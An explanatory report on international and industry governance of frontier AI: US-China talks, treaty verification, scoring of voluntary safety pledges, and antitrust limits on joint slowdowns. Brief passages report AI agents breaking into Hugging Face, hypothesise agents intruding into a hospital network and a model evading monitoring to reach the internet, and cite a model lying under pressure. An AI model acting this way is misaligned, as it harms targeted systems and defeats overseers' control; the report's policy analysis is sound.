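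On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described American aims for the talks, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

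The announcements take the form of a political declaration and put no duty on any developer. Even the incident channel depends on domestic reporting rules, which the United States has only partly put in place. Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows of, and no general federal law requires AI developers to report them. California's law sends reports to a state office and covers only some incidents. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, Beijing might learn of it from the hospital before Washington could send a warning.

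The talks could still be useful before anyone signs a treaty. A treaty would need to define what counts as a dangerous model, and testing specialists who compare methods may find out whether the two countries could agree on a definition.

Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, two days before the White House announced the dialogue. Each could speak for his own company, but neither could commit the United States or any other Council member. The Council itself can impose duties on every UN member, including those that never agreed to them. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws against helping terrorists obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI would avoid the wait for ratifications, but each state would still have to write and enforce its own law. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it.

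### What a treaty might contain

Most proposals borrow from agreements on other dangerous technologies. The European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that called for, among other things, an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. An AI version would have to settle who may train the most capable models, and countries without a leading laboratory may object to a treaty that keeps them from having one.

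Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation certify countries whose laws and enforcement met a common standard. Each country would regulate its own companies. Members could refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or to export chips to those countries, which would give outsiders a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, similarly restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Ullas Gargi, a Meta engineer who signed the July letter, named the ozone treaty as a model.

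The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Such a ban would fail if even one country stayed out and developed it.

Dean Ball of OpenAI argued when he signed the July letter that coordination could start with just the United States and China, and that other countries would follow. A two-country agreement would be much easier to negotiate, but it would not directly bind a French or Emirati developer. The two governments would have to use chips, trade or diplomatic pressure to influence those developers.

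### Verification, rivalry and delay

A government will hesitate to restrain its own companies if it can't tell whether its rival is doing the same. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining it. Software is even easier to hide than a biological weapons laboratory.

Supporters answer that inspectors could watch the computing hardware. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit set out a method:

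1. Governments track who owns large numbers of advanced chips, so that nobody can build a big secret data centre.
2. The chips occasionally record snapshots of a model's weights during training.
3. The developer keeps a record of the data and methods that it used.
4. Inspectors repeat short stretches of the training and check that they get from one snapshot to the next.

If the results don't match, the developer has to explain why. The method suits a rule about very large training runs, because those need so many chips. It would miss small-scale retraining of an existing model, and it can't show what people do with a finished one. Inspectors would also need access that companies and defence ministries might refuse. No rival governments have yet relied on such a system, so it is a plausible but unproven answer to the problem.

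Rivalry makes agreement harder in other ways. Many Americans fear that a slowdown would give China the lead, and Chinese officials have reason to distrust an offer from the country that restricts their access to chips. Treaty supporters reply that a shared limit, unlike a slowdown by one country, need not change who is ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union showed that rivals can agree to limits when they negotiated arms control with missiles aimed at each other. But they could count missiles by satellite, and they had seen what a nuclear weapon does to a city. AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale, and governments disagree about whether it could.

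The Framework Convention has had only one ratification in two years, but treaties can move much faster. The Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped its members from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in August 1963, the Senate approved it in September, and it entered into force in October, about two months after it was signed. The three governments wanted the treaty and could detect most violations from a distance. Neither condition yet holds for an AI treaty between Washington and Beijing, so supporters have good reason to work on verification before a crisis, as the July letter asks.

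### Promises about models already released

A government can't honestly promise that nobody in its territory will use a particular open-weight model, because it can't find every copy. It could promise to make a serious effort to prevent such use. International lawyers call this a duty of conduct, as distinct from a duty to achieve a result. The state must take reasonable steps, but it doesn't break its promise merely because someone evades them.

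For models already in circulation, those steps might include:

- ordering hosting sites in its territory to take down listed models
- prosecuting people who use a model for serious crimes, and helping other countries investigate them
- warning other governments when someone discovers a dangerous ability in a widely shared model
- requiring cloud providers to report customers who rent enough computing power to retrain a model on a large scale
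- helping hospitals, banks and other likely targets to repair their software.

Another government could check most of these promises by looking for the law, the takedown order or the warning. But these measures would do little against a careful criminal who already had a copy.

A state can promise more about unreleased models than released ones, since it can forbid developers to publish a model until someone has tested it. The United States may be less free than China to impose such a ban. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty can't override the Constitution, so if the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, the president and Senate can't remove that protection by treaty. China could object that it was accepting a stricter duty than the United States could. The two governments might avoid most of the problem by agreeing on tests and incident reports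 for large developers instead of limits on publication.

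## Do pledges without penalties change what companies do?

Pledges have led several AI companies to publish safety documents that they probably would not have published otherwise, or at least not as soon. There is much less evidence that pledges change how companies test, secure or release their models. This matters for the White House Accord because a company could meet most of the accord's early deadlines with paperwork.

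### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, is the most detailed check of the 2023 pledges. The researchers scored 16 companies, the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its models and whether it rewarded people for reporting flaws. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The scores reflect evidence only up to 31 December 2024.

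The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
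| Testing by insiders and outsiders | 35% |
| Using AI on large social problems | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The top score overstates how well the companies did, because those whose models produced no audio or images got full credit for marking such content. The eight companies whose models did produce it still averaged about 84%, but six of them help run the coalition behind an industry standard for labelling content. Companies also scored well on reporting what their models could do. All of them did this, and it helps sell their products.

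The paper gives two figures for how well companies kept their commitment to secure model weights. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points, but the results table gives it full marks, which seems to explain the difference. Security is the worst-kept commitment on either figure, though companies have a good reason not to publish how they guard their weights, since the details could help thieves.

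The results on testing are more worrying. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered all the dangers listed in the commitments. They were also the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with the government, which they did through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The pledge may have encouraged those agreements, but no company earned the point without one.

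Some companies judged themselves more favourably than the researchers did. Meta counted its public releases as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* suggests that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, which would explain the gap without assuming that those companies took their promises more seriously. Inflection's result supports this explanation. It signed in July alongside much larger companies but scored only 36.7%, level with the lowest companies in the second group. The other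 six early signatories, which averaged 74.4%, all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers. The kind of company therefore seems to predict the score better than the date of signing does.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because the first 16 signatories promised to publish a specific document, a safety framework, before the Paris summit of February 2025. Others joined later, and the British government last added names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) a few days before the deadline.

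An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, apparently from around that time, lists 20 signatories. Eleven had published a framework, though xAI's was only a draft, and seven had not. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework, counting xAI's draft.

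The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, read the documents and was less impressed. It found that ten of the original 16 companies had failed to publicly fulfil every part of the promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The group found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including those that had published on time.

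The timing is nevertheless the best evidence that a pledge had some effect. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had all published frameworks. Five companies are unlikely to have finished the same kind of document at the same time by chance. This argument doesn't apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, which published their first frameworks in 2023, months before companies signed the pledge in Seoul.

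Progress slowed after the deadline. A late-2025 version of METR's list adds only Nvidia, and still shows 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu without a framework. Of the 12 published frameworks covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, eight state conditions for halting development, while those from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI do not. A company can refuse to release a model without halting its development, so the omission isn't necessarily a breach, but it makes these companies harder to hold to the central promise of Seoul.

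The record up to June 2026 comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and several of the experts share its worries, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. A less worried panel might have given higher grades, but its views would not change whether a company has published a framework.

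| Company | Signed in Seoul | Full framework published by June 2026 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Yes | No | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

Zhipu and Mistral had signed the pledge but were 16 months late, and their grades match those of the two companies that never signed. The Future of Life Institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, so Zhipu's pledge may have contributed little even to its D-. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published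 a framework, since Meta also released open-weight models and did publish one.

The leading companies have expanded some promises and weakened others. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation and the risks of using models internally. But the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if a model came close to a danger threshold.

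### Alleged breaches and the companies' answers

The best documented allegations come from the Midas Project. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several of them and the companies' replies, so readers get both sides of each dispute from the accuser.

The case against xAI is the simplest. In August 2025, six months late, the company published a fuller framework with an unusually clear pledge not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI responded that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking,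 lied 49% of the time. xAI may have worked to get it under the limit, which would mean the pledge changed what the company did, but a score that close to the limit could also be luck.

Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. Its framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had also done additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model since the update. If Google did run the extra tests, it may have kept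 its promise to evaluate the model and failed only to share the results.

OpenAI likewise defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its own framework ambiguous. All three companies interpreted their rules in a way that let them release their models, and no outsider could overrule them beforehand. We can't tell from these cases how often companies break their promises, because watchdogs look for breaches and have nothing to report when a company quietly delays a model to finish its tests.

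A strict pledge can also pressure a company to understate what its systems can do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. But his account suggests that a pledge may make a company less willing to find danger when it both measures the danger and pays for the precautions.

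### Published documents are poor evidence of conduct

The White House study and the *AI Safety Index* both rely mainly on what companies disclose. A company therefore loses points for guarding its weights well without saying so, and gains points for describing good security that it neglects. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

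Scores based on published policies can't capture conduct that comes to light only by accident. For example, the public learned from the chairman of OpenAI's safety committee, who was testifying in a lawsuit, that the committee had twice asked for a model to be delayed. A high score also doesn't rule out serious failures. OpenAI did best on the 2023 commitments, but its agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. That incident is a reason not to read the scores as measures of safety, though one incident can't discredit a scoring system, especially one whose evidence ends 18 months earlier.

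Even when companies set up what they promised, as they did with information sharing, outsiders can see little of the result. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had "successfully shared" such information. It did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident were involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether members exchange urgent warnings every week or have shared very little.

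### Would they have done it anyway?

Even perfect information about companies' conduct would leave the effect of a pledge uncertain. Careful companies may be more willing to sign because they have less to change. If they then behave better than others, the pledge may not be the cause. Anthropic's framework, for example, existed before the pledge that required it. Companies with bad reputations may also sign to improve them, which can make a pledge look less effective than it is.

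Nobody can observe what a signatory would have done without signing. Microsoft might have published a framework in February 2025 even without the Seoul deadline, perhaps because its customers wanted one or because it expected a law. The cluster of publications makes it less likely that the group as a whole would have published without the deadline, but it doesn't show what any one company would have done.

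Legislation has since made the effect of pledges harder to isolate, because SB 53 now also requires frameworks, as does Europe's code of practice for its signatories. The Future of Life Institute connects the fuller frameworks of 2026 with approaching legal deadlines. A framework published in 2024 or early 2025 is therefore better evidence about pledges than one published now.

Supporters could reply that the laws are a result of the pledges. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that several people said voluntary commitments give policymakers prototypes of possible policies. Wildeford compares the commitments to airlines' early safety practices, which later became the basis for federal rules. This argument is plausible, since California's legislature built SB 53 on frameworks that companies already had. But it credits pledges with helping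 legislators write laws, which is different from claiming that pledges work without laws.

### What a comparison group adds

Researchers have studied the same problem in the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical makers' trade association later launched a programme called Responsible Care, in which its members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices. In its early years, the programme had no explicit penalty for members who failed to do so.

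Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They had an advantage that nobody studying AI has yet, because since 1987 federal law had required American factories above a certain size to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, whether or not their owners had joined the programme. This let them compare members with non-members over several years, adjusting for each plant's size and line of business and giving more weight to the more toxic chemicals.

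To see why the non-members matter, suppose members' plants cut their releases from 100 tonnes to 80 over five years. The association could truthfully announce a 20% improvement. But if similar plants outside the programme went from 100 tonnes to 70 over the same period, something else was driving the improvement, such as new equipment or stricter laws, and the members were falling behind.

King and Lenox similarly found that members did not improve faster than non-members, and they found some evidence that members improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will benefit from a programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

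Members and non-members may differ in ways that no one has measured, which could distort comparisons between them. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study and still found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%. But in separate work, they found that membership reduced accidents. One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI pledges may work better against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model weights, than against harm to strangers.

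AI researchers can't simply repeat this method, because there are only a few frontier developers, most have signed a pledge of some kind, and no public register records every company's accidents in the same way. The incident reports that California now requires could be a start, since they cover both signatories and non-signatories. But the public summaries of those reports will be anonymised, so outsiders won't be able to compare the two groups.

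### What the Accord's first deadlines could show

The Accord's deadlines at the end of December 2026 and January 2027 offer a better test than most pledges do, because several leading companies didn't sign. Two of them, Amazon and Microsoft, could serve as a rough comparison group. If all six signatories name an auditor by the new year and neither Amazon nor Microsoft has one, the Accord will probably deserve some of the credit.

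If Amazon and Microsoft also hire auditors, the result will be hard to interpret. They might have followed the Accord's example, or all eight companies might have been preparing for Illinois's audit requirement or responding to customers alarmed by the summer's attacks. Microsoft also signed the Dumfries House Principles, so it isn't free of pledges.

A missed deadline would be more informative than a met one. Hiring an auditor costs a company of this size very little, and the White House has announced the date. If a signatory fails to hire one by then and faces no consequences, nobody should expect it to hold back a valuable model because of a pledge. If all six comply, that will show that a pledge can get companies to take cheap, visible steps on time, which the Seoul deadline had already suggested.

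Meeting either date would not show what a company does when a precaution is expensive. Suppose that in March 2027, two weeks before a launch, an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses one in five attempts by a model to reach the open internet. The company could delay the launch, fix the monitoring afterwards, or argue that the auditor's test was unrealistic. Its choice would be far better evidence of the Accord's effect than the auditor's contract, but none of the announced milestones requires the company to publish the finding or its response.

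## Can competing companies bind one another?

A company can more easily take an expensive precaution when its competitors have to take it too. If AI developers could bind one another to the same precautions, the industry might supply the counterpart that governments lack. Competitors can give an association power over them by contract, as the American building contractors did for bargaining with unions. But no AI industry body has that power, and antitrust law makes it risky to create one that could hold developers to the costliest promise, which is to slow down.

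### The Frontier Model Forum and a regulator that brokers pay for

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing to a common body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, five days after the first White House pledges, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It develops good practice for testing and safety frameworks, helps fund outside research, and runs the agreement under which members warn one another of threats. It has announced no power to inspect members' laboratories, fine members or make them hold back a model. It could presumably expel a company, which would lose some prestige and the other members' warnings but could keep training models.

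American stockbrokers answer to a private body with much more power. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is an industry-funded non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 firms. It writes rules for them, demands documents and testimony, and can fine a firm or expel it. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to such an association, so an expelled firm has to give up most of its business.

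The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. Government supervision can also protect an industry body from antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to the fixed commissions that stock exchanges set, because Congress had given the SEC power over those commissions.

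To give the Frontier Model Forum similar powers, Congress would have to make membership a condition of selling or training frontier models, and an agency would have to supervise the rules. Officials would then have a body to deal with, but its authority would come from a statute rather than the companies' agreement.

### What the European carmakers promised

An industry association can also make a promise on its members' behalf without having any power over them. In July 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about 25% less than in 1995. The Commission said it would propose a law if the carmakers failed.

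The target was an average across all the association's members. Suppose it had two members of equal size, one selling cars that emitted 130 grams and the other cars that emitted 170. Their average would be 150, so the association would have missed its target of 140. The Commission would have had nobody to hold responsible, because the first company had done better than 140 and the second had never promised to reach any figure of its own.

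In 2008 the average new car sold in the EU emitted about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre, down from about 186 in 1995. The industry had achieved about 32 grams of the promised 46-gram cut, some of which might have happened anyway because many buyers were switching to diesel. In 2009 the EU passed a regulation that gave each manufacturer its own target and charged it for every gram above that. The industry average was supposed to reach 130 grams by 2015 and fell below 120. But these figures came from laboratory tests, and the gap between laboratory and on-road emissions widened substantially over the same years, so the law achieved less than the official figures suggest.

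The Commission had examined the 1998 promise under competition law and accepted it, partly because each carmaker remained free to choose its own level of emissions and to compete on technology. A promise that set a fixed emissions level for each company would have been easier to enforce but harder to defend under competition law.

### Why a company may slow down only if its rivals do

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down for a year. The table gives A's expected profit in billions of dollars, after subtracting its share of the losses from a possible accident. B's figures are the same. The last two columns add a third developer, C, which has signed no agreement and keeps racing.

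| | B slows, no C | B races, no C | B slows, C races | B races, C races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slows | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A races | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Without C, A does best by doing whatever B does. If B slows, A earns 8 by slowing and 6 by racing. If B races, A earns 1 by slowing and 3 by racing. So A should slow down if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. An inspector who can see inside B's laboratory might give A that confidence, even if nobody could punish B for cheating.

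Inspection would not be enough if a company could earn more by racing while the other slowed than by slowing too. If A could earn $10 billion this way, it would race regardless of what it expected B to do. The companies would then need a penalty of more than $2 billion for breaking the agreement.

C undermines the agreement even if A and B trust each other completely. If C races and B slows, A earns 4 by racing and 2 by slowing. A also does better by racing if B races too. These figures assume C is good enough to take A's customers. A developer several years behind would do much less damage.

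The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more general model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, both sides would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage. In another, the leader pauses while the other side rushes to catch up. The model suggests that the second situation ends when the company or country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

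Some evidence supports this reasoning. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no laboratory paused. Anthropic has said that stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a way to decide what to do next. But developers do sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. A company can accept a short delay more easily than one that would lose it the lead.

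### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a way for developers to slow down together. The law firm Holland & Knight summarises its three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each frontier developer, with access similar to an employee's. They check that the company follows its safety procedures, and they report incidents.
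2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that can break into software on its own might have to pass certain tests before its developer may improve or release it. The companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to build better AI.
3. Democratic and authoritarian governments seek agreements with inspections.

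A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to it. But the blogger thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says neither has given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators may also depend on the companies they watch. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator.

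The second step requires competitors to agree with one another, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". He asked the government to mediate between the laboratories or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But a waiver that covers only conversations would not protect companies that then adopted limits together.

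### How antitrust law treats an agreement to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anyone who sues must show that separate companies made an agreement and that it was unreasonable. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", which means the companies may not argue that they had good reasons. These include price fixing and, usually, agreements between competitors to limit what they produce.

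A joint promise to hold back new models looks a lot like a limit on production. The Supreme Court has sometimes declined to treat such limits as automatically illegal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, it applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless the teams agree on some rules, though the NCAA still lost. AI developers would struggle to make the same argument, since each can build a model without the others.

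A safety justification might not make the agreement lawful even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, although none has yet said so, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them.

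The government has also objected to agreements that slow down a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting that they had done so. That agreement delayed equipment that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying something they consider dangerous. Despite this difference, a judge who followed the engineers' case could decide that the companies had no right to agree on a delay.

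How an arrangement works matters as much as its purpose. This table draws on Felstead and on an analysis published by Mondaq.

| What the companies do | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| They warn one another of a vulnerability or an attack | Usually lawful |
| They test models together | Usually the rule of reason, depending on the details |
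| Each hires the same auditor, whose tests can trigger a pause | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| They agree when to stop training or when to release models | Serious risk of being illegal per se |

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the shared auditor. Under their proposal, a developer would stop work on a model that failed a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers would pause work on similar models until somebody had dealt with the danger. Felstead finds separate contracts with an auditor easier to defend, but notes that one company's failed test would still stop another company's product.

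Felstead observes that the features that would make a joint pause binding also help a plaintiff prove that competitors made an agreement. Courts also refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so if developer A stopped training and developer B secretly carried on, A could not expect a judge to make B keep its promise. A might also have to pay damages to its own customers. Successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even when the federal government chooses not to.

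Competitors can also use safety rules to shut others out. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), steel producers packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic electrical piping out of its model code. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws could apply. *The "Safety" Cartel* (AI Central) reports a similar concern about Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that Anthropic allowed to use its Mythos model to look for security flaws. Members got access to an unusually capable model that their competitors lacked. The signatories of the Accord run some of the same risks when they meet regularly to set standards.

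### What the existing safe harbours cover

Companies have more protection when they share warnings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to break antitrust law. A company could tell its rivals how attackers got past its safeguards, but the statement contains no similar assurance about sharing the release date of its next model. A 2015 statute went further by exempting the sharing of cyber-threat information from antitrust law, but it lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 before Congress temporarily renewed it.

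The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research what Holland & Knight calls partial protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge a research venture under the rule of reason, and if the venture has notified the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. Six developers could rely on the act to build better safety tests together. But it generally doesn't protect terms that restrict what members research on their own, and an agreement to slow down would consist of such terms.

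Competitors can also jointly ask Congress for a law that would limit competition. Under a doctrine that began with a 1961 case about railways, this does not violate the Sherman Act. So Anthropic and OpenAI can campaign together for a compulsory slowdown, though they may not be able to agree between themselves to slow down.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could go further. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. The attorney general must first find that a plan less harmful to competition would not work. Federal officials used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate companies that made and distributed medical supplies. An administration that wanted an AI slowdown might use it without waiting for Congress, if it could connect the slowdown to national defence.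 Trump, however, has promised never to stifle AI.

Companies also lack general guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, but AI Central reported in July that they had not issued one.

### The replies to Amodei

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson responded three days after the essay appeared. Speaking for himself, he said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, The Indian Express reported. He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules. Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with those companies, but Cohere is also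 the kind of outsider that an agreement among the leaders could harm.

The Justice Department was more open. *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reported that the administration was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to deal with AI. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, said any frontier laboratory that wanted a meeting would get one, but none had asked. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, by contrast, reported that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, possibly after Woodward spoke.

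The department was already watching the industry before the essay. In April, Woodward's predecessor, Omeed Assefi, said his staff talked "every single day" about how to keep American AI strong without allowing unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By then, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

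Several people thought developers already had the legal permission Amodei was asking for. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, said the law already allowed "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". They are probably right about warnings and joint tests. But neither comment shows that competitors could legally agree on how fast to develop AI, the part of Amodei's proposal that most needs legal protection.

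### The subscribers' lawsuit

Later in September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs claim the companies agreed on a slowdown, largely on 12 September, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly supported Amodei's essay. They also claim that subscribers will get less for their money. They argue in the complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

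The plaintiffs first have to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an antitrust complaint must include facts that plausibly suggest one, and that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. Four executives who publicly endorse the same idea have not necessarily promised one another anything. The companies can also argue that Amodei was asking for government help, which the law on lobbying may protect. The plaintiffs would have a much better case with private messages in which the companies agreed how long to wait or which training runs to cut. They would also have to show that subscribers lost something because of the agreement, not because a company paused after its own accident.

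### What would settle the question

Developers could ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. The department can respond quickly; in 2020 the antitrust agencies promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days. A letter would suit a specific plan, such as six developers using the same auditor. But it would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing, and the department could change its mind.

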